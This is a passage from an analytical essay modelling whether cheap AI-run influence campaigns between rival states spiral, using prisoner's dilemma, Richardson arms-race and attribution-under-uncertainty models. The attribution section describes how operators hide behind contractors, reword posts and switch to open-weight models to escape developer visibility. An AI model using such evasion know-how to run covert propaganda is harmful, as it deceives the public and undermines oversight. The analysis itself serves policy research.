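Tomz and Weeks conclude that interference can divide and weaken a country without provoking the demand for retaliation that a military attack would. This makes war less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that interferes on one party's behalf can expect that party's supporters to be less eager for revenge. But Belmark's reply attacks Arvia's army rather than one of its parties, so no large group of Arvians would obviously benefit from it, and the public might unite against the insult. Their experiments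 concerned American elections, so they don't show how people would respond to a campaign aimed at their soldiers. A government also doesn't need public support for a reply it intends to keep secret.

The political scientist Christopher Whyte argues that looking for tit-for-tat exchanges misses escalation that occurs through the target's domestic politics. Suppose Belmark's government decides to ignore the hospital rumours. A hard-line party campaigns against the government's weakness, wins the election, and a year later sends patrol boats to the fishing grounds. A database that matched each operation with a reply in kind would record this one as unanswered, even though relations had become far more dangerous.

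The American campaigns against China that grew partly out of Russia's 2016 operation are a real example, and a search limited to American replies to Russia would have missed the connection. The experiments by Tomz and Weeks also support the first step in Whyte's argument, since interference did change what voters thought and wanted, but they don't support the assumption that this change must lead to escalation. A country whose parties disagree about whether the interference was wrong may be too divided to respond.

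Whyte's argument is also difficult to test. Relations between rivals worsen for many reasons, and a researcher who looks long enough could trace almost any hostile policy back to some earlier act of interference. Showing that he is right would require records that officials or candidates cited the operation, and that policy changed because they prevailed. His argument is a good reason not to treat the shortage of direct replies in the cyber data as proof of restraint, but it isn't evidence that hidden escalation is common.

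### How far the comparison holds

Like cyber operations, influence operations are deniable and do little physical harm. Those two features have probably done the most to keep cyber conflict contained. A target that wants to avoid a confrontation can pretend not to know who was responsible, and it has no deaths to avenge. Sukin and Hedgecock's results suggest that deniability also encourages small escalations, and there is no obvious reason why propaganda would be different.

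A cyberattack often depends on a flaw that defenders can repair once they have seen it, so a government that has found a way into a rival's power grid has some reason to save it for an important occasion. Propaganda isn't used up in the same way. Arvia can repeat the hospital story before the next election, and the model that wrote it will work just as well. But Arvia can lose its accounts, and the ones that people trust take months to replace. Governments may therefore hold back their most trusted accounts, much as they hold back their best cyberattacks, while freely using those that are easy to replace.

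Propagandists also don't need to break into anything first. The most impressive cyberattacks usually take long preparation and a capable organisation, which limits how many governments can carry them out and how quickly those governments can respond to a provocation. Any government that can hire a contractor can start posting propaganda within days, although few people may read it.

Influence operations are less dangerous than network intrusions in one respect. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how a state that steps up its intrusions to protect itself can push its rival into more intrusive spying. An intruder in a power grid may be gathering information or preparing an attack, and the grid's owner may not be able to tell which. A fake account posing as a pensioner does not give Arvia's generals reason to fear that their radar is about to fail.

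The largest difference is the role of the public. Most cyberattacks hit machines, whereas an influence operation tries to change the opinions of the voters who will judge their government's response. If Arvia's campaign succeeds, people in Belmark may oppose retaliation because they now distrust their own ministers more than they distrust Arvia. If the government exposes the campaign, they may demand a harsher reply than the cabinet wanted, after learning that foreigners posed as their neighbours. Past attacks on power grids and film studios offer little guidance on which reaction to expect.

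## In which models does repeated retaliation settle down, and in which does it spiral?

Nobody has yet observed two governments exchange cheap automated campaigns for years, so there is no historical evidence on whether such an exchange would die down, but simple models can at least show what the outcome depends on. The most useful models come from research on cooperation, arms races and election interference, and their variables have to be adapted somewhat to fit Arvia and Belmark.

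### Two governments that copy each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means holding back, and defecting means attacking the other country with an influence operation. The payoffs are the conventional ones, and higher is better.

| | Belmark holds back | Belmark attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia holds back | 3 each | Arvia 0, Belmark 5 |
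| Arvia attacks | Arvia 5, Belmark 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists call the payoff of 5 the temptation (T), 3 the reward (R), 1 the punishment (P) and 0 the sucker's payoff (S). Whatever Belmark does, Arvia does better in that round by attacking, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for Belmark, so both attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

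If the game repeats, each government has a reason to hold back, because the other can answer an attack in the next round. The simplest strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which starts by holding back and then copies the other side's last move. It won both computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000), Axelrod explains that a round can stand for the time a player needs to notice and respond to the other's move. In an arms race, that might be a yearly budget cycle. For the KGB's jazz-magazine joke it was five months, and with AI it could be a day.

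Tit-for-tat works badly once there is noise, meaning that a government sometimes carries out a move wrongly or misreads the other's. Belmark's agents might post something no minister approved, or Arvia's analysts might blame Belmark for complaints that came from real pensioners. Suppose each side gets its move wrong with probability e in every round, attacking when it should have held back or holding back when it should have attacked. If Belmark attacks in a share a of rounds, Arvia copies it and attacks in a share

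(1 − e)a + e(1 − a).

In the long run both attack equally often, so this has to equal a. The only solution is a = ½, so two tit-for-tat players with any error rate above zero end up attacking half the time and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. They would do equally well by tossing coins. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) credits this result to the game theorist Per Molander.

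The error rate affects how soon the trouble starts. If each side errs 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one errs in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent, so the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. That is about four years if rounds are monthly and seven weeks if daily.

The effect of a mistaken attack depends on whether the governments move simultaneously or alternately. If they move simultaneously, Belmark retaliates for Arvia's mistaken attack just as Arvia returns to restraint. Arvia then answers that retaliation, and the two take turns attacking until another error breaks the pattern. If they move alternately, each replying to the other's latest move, a single error leads to unbroken mutual attack, as Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise*. Real exchanges of propaganda are probably closer to the alternating case. With a 1 per cent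 error rate, a run of attacks would last about 100 moves before a mistaken act of restraint ended it.

### Forgiving some attacks

Generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other side but lets some attacks go unanswered, solves most of this problem. If both governments ignore one attack in three, a mistaken attack draws a reply two times in three, and each reply draws another at the same rate. On average, the mistake sets off two further attacks before the exchange ends. With a 1 per cent error rate, each side holds back about 97 per cent of the time and averages 2.97 points.

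Belmark could forgive more often still, but then Arvia could exploit it. Suppose that Belmark forgives a share q of attacks, and Arvia slips in one attack before returning to good behaviour. Arvia gains 2 points in that round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round Belmark retaliates with probability 1 − q, and Arvia gets 0 instead of 3. The attack does not pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

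In general, the highest safe level of forgiveness is the lower of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The second limit stops Arvia from profiting by attacking in every round. The formula goes back to Molander and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage from noise without inviting exploitation. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable when players take turns.

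Strict retaliation is still useful at the start. Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of strategies in which the more successful ones spread. When Grim repeated this with 121 strategies, those that nearly always attacked did best at first. By the 250th generation, a slightly imperfect tit-for-tat had nearly eliminated them. More generous strategies then replaced it, ending with one that forgave about three attacks in ten. Two hostile governments are not an evolving population, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. But it would make sense for Belmark to answer a rival's first attacks reliably and become more lenient once the rival mostly holds back.

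Another remedy is contrition, in which a government that has attacked by mistake accepts the retaliation without responding to it. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster against players who have. But contrition only helps if the government at fault knows it is at fault. If Arvia's ministers never learned about the marketing firm's hospital rumours, they would not think they deserved Belmark's campaign. Contrition also fails when the mistake is in the target's analysis, because then neither government thinks it has done anything wrong.

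So far the errors have run equally in both directions, which is unrealistic for covert operations. An intelligence service is much more likely to miss a real campaign than to invent one. Suppose two tit-for-tat governments wrongly see an attack in 1 per cent of quiet rounds and miss a third of real attacks. They then attack in

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.33) ≈ 3 per cent

of rounds, about the same as with deliberate forgiveness. Missed attacks calm the exchange because nobody answers them. But they also use up the forgiveness a government can safely afford. If Belmark misses more than one attack in three, Arvia profits from attacking even if Belmark answers every campaign it finds.

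### Cheaper attacks

A government loses points on operations only in rounds when it attacks. If AI cuts that loss by k points per operation, T and P both rise by k while R and S stay the same. A single attack now gains Arvia 2 + k, so the highest safe level of forgiveness becomes (1 − k)/3. The table gives the results for a 1 per cent error rate when both governments forgive as much as they safely can.

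| Saving per attack (k) | Highest safe forgiveness | Further attacks set off by one mistake | Share of rounds each side holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1/30 | 29 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | no end until another mistake | 50% |

The first half of the saving does little harm, and most of the damage comes just before k reaches 1. Governments may therefore get little warning. Two of them could halve the cost of their campaigns, notice no change in each other's behaviour, and then see peace break down after a further saving of the same size. At k = 1 the exchange also stops being a standard prisoner's dilemma, because taking turns to attack gives each side an average payoff of (6 + 0)/2 = 3, the same as peace.

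Governments also discount the future, which weakens any threat of later punishment. Axelrod proved that no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself if the weight a player gives the next round, relative to the current one, exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). This weight must exceed 2/3 with the original payoffs and 5/6 at k = 0.5. At k = 1 it must exceed 1, so a player would have to care more about the next round than the current one.

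Speed helps here. Suppose that Arvia's ministers care half as much about what happens in a year as about what happens today. If Belmark takes five months to reply, they give the reply a weight of

0.5^(5/12) ≈ 0.75.

That is enough to deter them with the original payoffs but not when k = 0.5. A reply within a month has a weight of 0.94, which is enough in both cases. So fast retaliation can partly offset the effect of low cost, though no reply is fast enough when k = 1.

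Fast replies also leave less time for checking. The 97 per cent figure is based on each side making a mistake in one round out of a hundred. If daily rounds raised that error rate to 5 per cent, two governments that forgave one attack in three would be at peace only 87.5 per cent of the time, and would make their first mistake within about ten days.

Harsher punishment could still deter Arvia when tit-for-tat cannot. A government that answered one attack by attacking forever would need its rival to give the next round a weight of only (2 + k)/4, which is 0.75 at k = 1. Permanent retaliation is the most effective threat available, but Axelrod calls it a very dangerous strategy to use. In his second tournament it came 52nd out of 62 and did worst of the 39 strategies that never attacked first. Its opponents could not know about the threat until they had set it off, and a single misreading starts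 a permanent fight. With a 1 per cent error rate, that would happen after about 50 rounds. Cheaper attacks therefore push governments towards the punishments that do most damage after a mistake. A standing order to launch campaigns until somebody cancels it closely resembles this strategy.

### Restraint and reaction

In the prisoner's dilemma a government either attacks or holds back, so the attacks can become more frequent but never larger. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations in which each side's level can rise without limit. Smith (2020) reviews them in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Applied to propaganda, they become:

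change in Arvia's level = reaction × Belmark's level − restraint × Arvia's level + grievance

change in Belmark's level = reaction × Arvia's level − restraint × Belmark's level + grievance

In this example, a level of 1 stands for 100 active fake accounts, and rates are monthly. With a reaction of 0.3, Arvia adds 30 accounts a month for every 100 that Belmark runs. With a restraint of 0.5, Arvia would lose half its accounts each month if it added no new ones, because platforms remove them, money runs out or ministers get nervous. Richardson called restraint "fatigue". A grievance of 1 means that Arvia adds 100 accounts a month even if Belmark does nothing, perhaps because of the fishing grounds. Each government can have its own values.

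The exchange is stable only if the product of the two restraint terms exceeds the product of the two reaction terms. Suppose Arvia permanently adds 100 accounts. If both states have a reaction term of 0.3 and a restraint term of 0.5, Belmark eventually settles on 0.3 ÷ 0.5 × 100 = 60 more accounts in reply. Arvia answers those with 36 more, and the additions keep shrinking. If both restraint terms are only 0.25, Belmark answers the 100 accounts with 120, Arvia answers those with 144, and the additions keep growing.

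If both governments have a reaction of 0.3 and a grievance of 1 and start with no accounts, the number each runs depends on restraint as follows.

| Restraint | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 226 | 455 | 500 | 500 (level 5) |
| 0.35 | 279 | 902 | 1,669 | 2,000 (level 20) |
| 0.25 | 324 | 1,644 | 10,099 | no limit |

Lowering restraint from 0.5 to 0.35 quadruples the final level, and lowering it further to 0.25 makes the level grow without limit. An analyst would struggle to tell the three exchanges apart after three months, because grievance accounts for most of the early growth in all of them. The exchange at 0.35 eventually levels off but is still growing after three years, so steady growth is weak evidence of a spiral.

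AI most obviously weakens restraint, since cheaper accounts take longer to exhaust a budget, but platforms can restore some of it by removing accounts faster. The effect of speed depends on which terms speed up. If all three terms became ten times as large, the final levels and the stability condition would stay the same, and the governments would reach those levels ten times sooner. But if only reaction doubled, to 0.6, because software now writes the replies while budget reviews and platform investigations take as long as before, a restraint of 0.5 would no longer prevent a spiral.

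One government can stop the spiral alone by reacting less strongly. If both governments have a restraint of 0.25 and Belmark cuts its reaction from 0.3 to 0.1, the product of the restraint terms (0.0625) exceeds the product of the reaction terms (0.03). The exchange then settles at about 1,700 Arvian accounts and 1,100 Belmark accounts. Belmark's opposition parties might not accept being outnumbered.

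Adding a third country can instead cause escalation, even when every pair of countries would be stable on its own, as Smith notes. With a restraint of 0.5 and a reaction of 0.3, two countries settle at 500 accounts each. If a third country with the same values joins, each country reacts to two rivals, for a combined reaction of 0.6. This exceeds the restraint of 0.5, so all three escalate without limit. The most reassuring row of the table therefore applies only if Arvia and Belmark have no other rivals.

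### Do audiences put a ceiling on it?

Richardson's equations allow the number of fake accounts to grow forever, but the number of people reading them cannot. Suppose, then, that neither government reacts to any accounts beyond the other's first 5,000, because nobody would see the extra posts. Even in the unstable case, with a restraint of 0.25, the reaction can then add at most 1,500 accounts a month, and each side levels off at

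(1,500 + 100) ÷ 0.25 = 6,400 accounts.

The objection therefore holds against unlimited growth in the number of accounts if governments react to what audiences see, but they may not. An intelligence service that reports 20,000 hostile accounts will alarm ministers whether or not anyone reads the posts. A government that has saturated one audience can also move on to another, such as the other side's soldiers, or switch from posting complaints to forging orders. Because the equations track a single quantity, they would show such an exchange levelling off even as it became more dangerous.

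Richardson's equations have also described real arms races rather poorly. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two alliances before the First World War, and took its exponential growth as support. But spending could have grown in the same way if each country had been responding to its own arms industry or to a third country. Smith finds limited evidence that such equations hold steadily over time, even for military budgets. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were one of the better cases, and the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. The equations also don't include a decision to use force, so runaway spending in them could lead to bankruptcy as easily as to war.

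Richardson admitted that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This seems a serious weakness in a model of governments, which employ people to think ahead, but it fairly describes software carrying out a standing order. Economists have since derived similar equations for states that choose the best available strategy. A model of election interference goes further and assumes that both sides have perfect foresight.

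### Planning ahead for election day

*Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (Dewhurst, Danforth and Dodds, 2019) models two intelligence services. Red wants candidate A to win an election in Blue's country, and Blue wants to limit Red's effect. Blue only defends and does not retaliate by interfering in Red's country, but the model still shows how each side's effort responds to the other's.

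The race has a running score x, which is zero when the polls are tied, negative when A is ahead and positive when candidate B is ahead. Left alone, x wanders at random. Interference adds a push:

change in x = (Red's effort + Blue's effort) × time + random movement.

Red's effort is negative when it helps A, and Blue's is positive when it pushes back. Each side's loss includes the square of its own effort, so doubling the effort quadruples that part of the loss. Each side may also benefit when the other exerts effort, so the model subtracts λ times the square of the other's effort from its loss. The loss also includes a penalty that depends on x on election day. Red's penalty might rise smoothly as A does worse, or it might take one value if A wins and another if A loses, whatever the margin. Blue's might grow gradually with Red's apparent effect, or jump once the result is too far from a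 tie.

Each service works backwards from election day. At every moment it knows its expected future cost, V, for every possible state of the polls, on the assumption that both sides will play as well as they can from then on. Pushing x a little costs the square of the effort and changes V in proportion to its slope. The best effort is therefore

effort = −½ × (slope of V with respect to x).

Each side works harder when a small shift in the polls would reduce its penalty more. With smooth penalties, such a shift has only a moderate effect on the penalty. In one example that Dewhurst and colleagues simulate, Red starts strongly and eases off while Blue gradually increases its resistance, and A still tends to win.

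An all-or-nothing penalty changes this because the slope becomes very steep if the race is tied the day before the vote, when a tiny push could decide the outcome. In the simplest case the paper solves, the opponent commits to constant effort. If that effort is close to zero and the race stays tied, the best response grows in proportion to 1 ÷ √(time left), so it is ten times as great one day before the election as 100 days before. If one candidate is far ahead by then, the best response falls to almost nothing.

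When both sides respond to each other, an all-or-nothing attitude on one side is enough to start an arms race. Average effort rises fastest on that side, but both sides' efforts become much larger and more erratic as the vote approaches. Dewhurst and colleagues show this with λ = 3, a setting in which each side gains a lot by draining the other's resources. The result is clearest under that assumption and might be milder between governments that only want to save their own money.

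In this game, foresight therefore causes an arms race, because each side can see exactly how valuable the last push will be. A government has all-or-nothing aims if it wants a particular candidate to win a close election, but not if it wants to weaken trust in elections, because then it gains a little from each additional person who doubts them. An arms race over an election result also ends on election day, whereas a dispute over fishing grounds would continue after it.

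Cheaper operations do not save money here either. If Red's penalty rises linearly with x and Blue has committed to a fixed plan, halving the price of effort makes Red double its effort. Total cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling effort at half the price doubles Red's total cost.

The paper then fits the game to the 2016 US election, using polls and 363,131 tweets from Russian troll accounts over the 102 days from the end of the Democratic convention. A statistical model first estimates how hard Red and Blue were working each day, and a search then finds the version of the game that best reproduces those estimates. The match is poor for the first two weeks and good after that. This is modest support, for several reasons:

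- Nobody observed Blue's effort. The statistical model infers it from the polls and tweets, so a televised debate that moved voters could show up as American counter-interference.
- Tweets stand in for Red's whole campaign, including the hacking and leaking. The paper also describes the accounts as linked to Russian military intelligence, whereas they belonged to the Internet Research Agency.
- The game has 23 adjustable parameters and one election to explain. The paper gives two sets of fitted values. In the main text, Blue gains about twelve times as much as Red from the other's spending, while in a figure caption the two are nearly equal.
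- Dewhurst and colleagues attribute a huge burst of tweets on 6 October to the US government's public accusation that Russia had hacked the Democrats. The government published that accusation on 7 October.

The game also assumes that effort changes poll results, but Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing these accounts' posts and changing one's vote. The fit shows that the game can reproduce the rough shape of one campaign, but it does not test the arms race result. That would require comparing elections in which the foreign government had different aims.

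### If the attacks hardly matter

Most campaigns reach few people and persuade fewer, so governments might lose interest. To check this with simpler payoffs, suppose an operation is worth 3 to its sponsor, costs 1 to run and does 3 worth of harm to the target. The sponsor's profit is 2, and the highest safe level of forgiveness is 1 minus the ratio of profit to harm, or 1/3 as before.

Suppose that operations work only a tenth as well, so the gain and the harm are both 0.3. At the old cost of 1, every attack loses 0.7, and a sensible government stops. But if AI cuts the cost to 0.1, each attack makes a profit of 0.2 and the highest safe forgiveness is 1/3 again, so the game is the same as before with smaller stakes. If the cost falls further, to 0.01, the highest safe forgiveness drops to about 1/30, and the exchange is harder to calm than when operations worked well.

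Weak effects therefore end an exchange only if costs have not fallen as far. Reaching an audience is still expensive, so many campaigns may well cost more than they are worth. But governments act on what they believe a campaign gains them, and an agency that reports its own results has little reason to conclude that its campaigns fail. An exchange can therefore continue even when it isn't worthwhile, though the harm stays small as long as nobody escalates to something else.

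### Threats that are easier to believe

The argument for cheap retaliation is that it makes threats more credible. In the original game, Belmark always does better by answering an attack than by ignoring it, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But suppose Belmark is a small country without a propaganda service, and building a campaign from scratch is so expensive that answering an attack would leave it with −0.5. Arvia can then predict that Belmark will do nothing, so it attacks and collects 5 in every round.

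If AI then saves both governments 1 point per operation, answering leaves Belmark with 0.5, so it will answer. Arvia would now get 6 from each attack if Belmark didn't reply, but it gets 2 when Belmark does, which is less than the 3 it would get from peace. By making retaliation worthwhile for Belmark, AI has given Arvia a reason to stop attacking steadily. The earlier calculations left out this benefit because they assumed that both sides could always hit back.

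Lower costs most benefit countries that previously could not retaliate. Where both governments already could, lower costs mostly add to the temptation to attack. The same saving also makes attacking more tempting for Belmark, raising its payoff for attacking a peaceful Arvia from 3.5 to 4.5. Arvia will hold back only if it also believes that Belmark will stop once Arvia does, which is harder to believe as costs fall.

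## How does uncertain attribution change the case for retaliating?

In a game with two players, a government that detects an attack knows who launched it. Real governments have several rivals, some of which hire private firms. Belmark's cabinet was only about 80 per cent sure that Arvia's government had paid for the hospital rumours. If it retaliates against the wrong country, it punishes an innocent government and leaves the guilty one unpunished. The possibility of such mistakes also changes how potential attackers behave, including those that nobody suspects.

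### How investigators trace an influence operation

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence for attribution into three kinds. Technical evidence concerns the equipment and money behind an operation, such as who registered a website, which sites share a server and who paid for the adverts. Payment records are often the strongest evidence, but investigators usually need legal powers or a company's cooperation to see them. Behavioural evidence concerns how operators spread their material, such as several outlets publishing identical wording at once, or a story appearing on an aggregator before its supposed source has published it. Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and who stands to gain. It is more open to interpretation, since many people in Belmark could worry about rural hospitals without being influenced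 by Arvia.

Investigators also have access to different evidence. Outside researchers depend mostly on public posts and website records, and platforms restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025. Platforms have internal records, while intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit someone inside the firm. Leaks occasionally give outsiders similar evidence, as they did with the Chinese contractor GoLaxy. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the same three kinds of evidence, and the company expected to base most of its attributions on public sources alone.

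Investigators can identify a campaign's operators without knowing who is ultimately responsible. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between identifying a machine, the person using it and the party ultimately responsible. Belmark's analysts have found a marketing firm but are less sure about its client. In the Central African Republic case, Facebook similarly named people associated with the French military but not the French state. Even with all three kinds of evidence, investigators may only be able to narrow a state's role to a range of possibilities. Smith and colleagues were highly confident that Russia was behind one campaign about corruption, but placed its role somewhere between shaping the campaign and coordinating it.

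*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators are usually less certain about who ordered an attack and why than about how it worked. The quality of attribution depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. It also depends on the stakes, because governments spend more on finding the culprit when the damage is greater. Most influence operations do little visible damage, so governments have less reason to spend money on attributing them.

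Governments must then decide how much certainty they need. On the British government's probability scale, 80 to 90 per cent counts as "highly likely", so Belmark's estimate only just qualifies. Many incidents are not attributed to any state. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It left the other 65 per cent unattributed, though China Observers reports that these also showed signs of coordination.

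### What AI has changed

Clumsy language used to expose operators, as it did with the Czechoslovak leaflets that a West German newspaper mocked. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that language clues were easy to fake, but still thought them worth checking. The security company Kaspersky, for instance, had found Spanish slang in the spying program Careto. Language models now write fluently in most major languages, so good grammar reveals little about the author, and an operator can add a telltale mistake on purpose. Software can also reword each post, which makes copied phrasing a less useful clue. The choice of model also proves little about who the operator is, since the Israeli firm IntelEye ran its agents on China's DeepSeek.

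Attribution is harder when a state hires a firm to run the fake accounts. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can hide their part in cyberattacks by delegating the work, and the EEAS reports that Russia and China outsource influence operations in a similar way. A contractor may have several clients, so identifying it narrows the list of suspects but may not reveal who ordered the operation.

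AI companies are a new source of evidence about who is behind an influence operation. When operators use a commercial model, its developer may see their drafts, their working hours and sometimes instructions that reveal the client. Anthropic traced one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. But if the operators run an open-weight model on their own server, no AI company sees any of this. The most careful operators have the strongest reason to switch to open-weight models, so the operations that companies report may increasingly be those of less careful operators.

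The United States has cut back its tracking of foreign influence operations. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of censoring Americans. The European Strategic Autonomy Monitor (2026) says that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, has since reported that the State Department stopped most of this work. American intelligence agencies can still intercept messages, but allies have lost a partner that helped them share evidence and make joint accusations credible.

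### Deterrence with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its information about whether an attack happened and who did it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

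The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- **False alarm.** It sees an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure.** It misses a real attack. When the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's nuclear centrifuges, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people.
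- **Misidentification.** It blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into US military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. American investigators blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The model measures payoffs on a scale where suffering retaliation costs an attacker 1, and hitting an innocent country costs the defender 1. An attacker gains x from a successful attack. The defender gains y from retaliating, perhaps because it disrupts the operation or satisfies voters. Each side knows its own value but can only estimate the others'. The defender retaliates when

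y > 1 − confidence that the suspect is guilty.

If Belmark's benefit from retaliating, y, is 0.25, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. An attacker goes ahead when its benefit from attacking, x, is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. That amount is smaller for a country that often suffers retaliation after false alarms, so such a country has less reason not to attack.

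The most important result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Suppose Belmark has a second rival, Corland. In any month, Arvia attacks with probability 0.2 and Corland with probability 0.05, and they never attack in the same month. Belmark detects every attack, and its analysts blame the right country 80 per cent of the time.

| | Analysts blame Arvia | Analysts blame Corland |
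|---|---|---|
| Arvia attacked | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Corland attacked | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |

When the analysts blame Arvia, they are right 0.16 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 94 per cent of the time. When they blame Corland, they are right only half the time, because Arvia attacks so often that its few misidentified attacks are as common as Corland's correctly identified ones. If Arvia doubles its rate to 0.4, a report blaming Corland is right

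0.04 ÷ (0.08 + 0.04) = 1/3 of the time.

Suppose Belmark retaliates whenever it is at least 50 per cent sure who attacked it. At first, it retaliates after four in five of Corland's attacks. Once Arvia has doubled its rate of attack, Belmark never retaliates against Corland, although Arvia didn't intend to protect it. Corland can then raise its own rate almost to 0.1 before Belmark becomes sure enough to retaliate against it again. If Corland does so, Belmark faces nearly twice as many attacks from the two states combined.

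The model has only one equilibrium, so this escalation has a limit. How suspect a country is depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If all of them double their attack rates, each is as suspect as before and faces the same retaliation per attack.

The example overstates how often Belmark's reports are right because it leaves out false alarms. These are probably common, since influence operations imitate ordinary political complaints. Suppose that in 4 per cent of the months without an attack, Belmark's analysts mistake real citizens' complaints for a Corland campaign. At the original attack rates, this adds wrong reports in 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 of all months, and a report blaming Corland is right only 36 per cent of the time.

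Baliga and colleagues conclude that deterring rivals one at a time is a mistake. They criticise the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing on Russia and China, because other countries could then attack more freely, which would make it harder to attribute attacks to those two. A defender that can commit to a policy should direct extra threats at the countries most likely to be deterred, such as those whose attacks are easy to identify, even if other countries are more aggressive.

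### When better attribution weakens deterrence

In this model, deterrence always gets stronger when the defender raises fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and can identify who launched them. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to tell who did it, because each unclear case makes the defender doubt the clearer ones.

In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia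 starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli too. In the end Iran never retaliates and both countries always attack. Software that detects fake accounts without showing who runs them could have a similar effect.

Seeking too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose that American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding it makes them certain who attacked, but when it's missing they now have less reason to suspect North Korea than before. In the paper's example, the code turns up in only a quarter of attacks, so retaliating only when it's found isn't enough to deter North Korea, and the chance that it attacks rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Similarly, if Belmark came to expect a leaked contract in every case, Arvia could reduce suspicion by keeping its contracts secret.

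These results depend on the attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. If Belmark improved its attribution secretly, it could only gain. The results also don't mean that better evidence is usually harmful, since it still makes retaliation more accurate for any given rate of attack.

### Committing to retaliate

After an attack, the defender weighs only the benefits and risks of retaliating, so it retaliates less than it would have wanted to promise beforehand. Baliga and colleagues find that if the defender can commit in advance, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more, than it would otherwise. The defender could commit by publishing a doctrine or by authorizing military commanders to respond without asking first.

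But Belmark should promise to hold back on weak evidence as well as to retaliate on strong evidence. In one example, the defender may receive a weak or a strong signal of an attack. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after either. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. This deters the attacker when its motive is weak, and because attacks are then rarer, a weak signal is more likely to be a false alarm.

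In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence. When the evidence is uncertain, the defender may choose the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one. This is a serious objection to cheap automated retaliation. If Belmark would otherwise have imposed sanctions on Arvia, having fake accounts ready might tempt its ministers into a response that Arvia barely notices. If Belmark would otherwise have done nothing, the accounts could still help deter Arvia.

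The model's case for heavier punishment deserves less weight because the game ends once the defender has retaliated. Arvia never responds to Belmark's retaliation, and an innocent Corland never takes revenge, so the model cannot produce a cycle of escalating retaliation. Baliga and colleagues suggest extending it to let every country both attack and defend. Mistakes might then spread as each victim retaliates against the wrong country. But a victim that can't tell who attacked it may do nothing, in which case poor attribution would keep the conflict from widening.

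### When blame is worthwhile

A government can also identify the culprit correctly and still gain nothing by accusing it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the decision whether to accuse as a game between one attacker and one victim. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame, which means it might lose trade or allies, or suffer a counterattack, if the victim accuses it. The victim either knows whether the attacker is vulnerable or has to guess.

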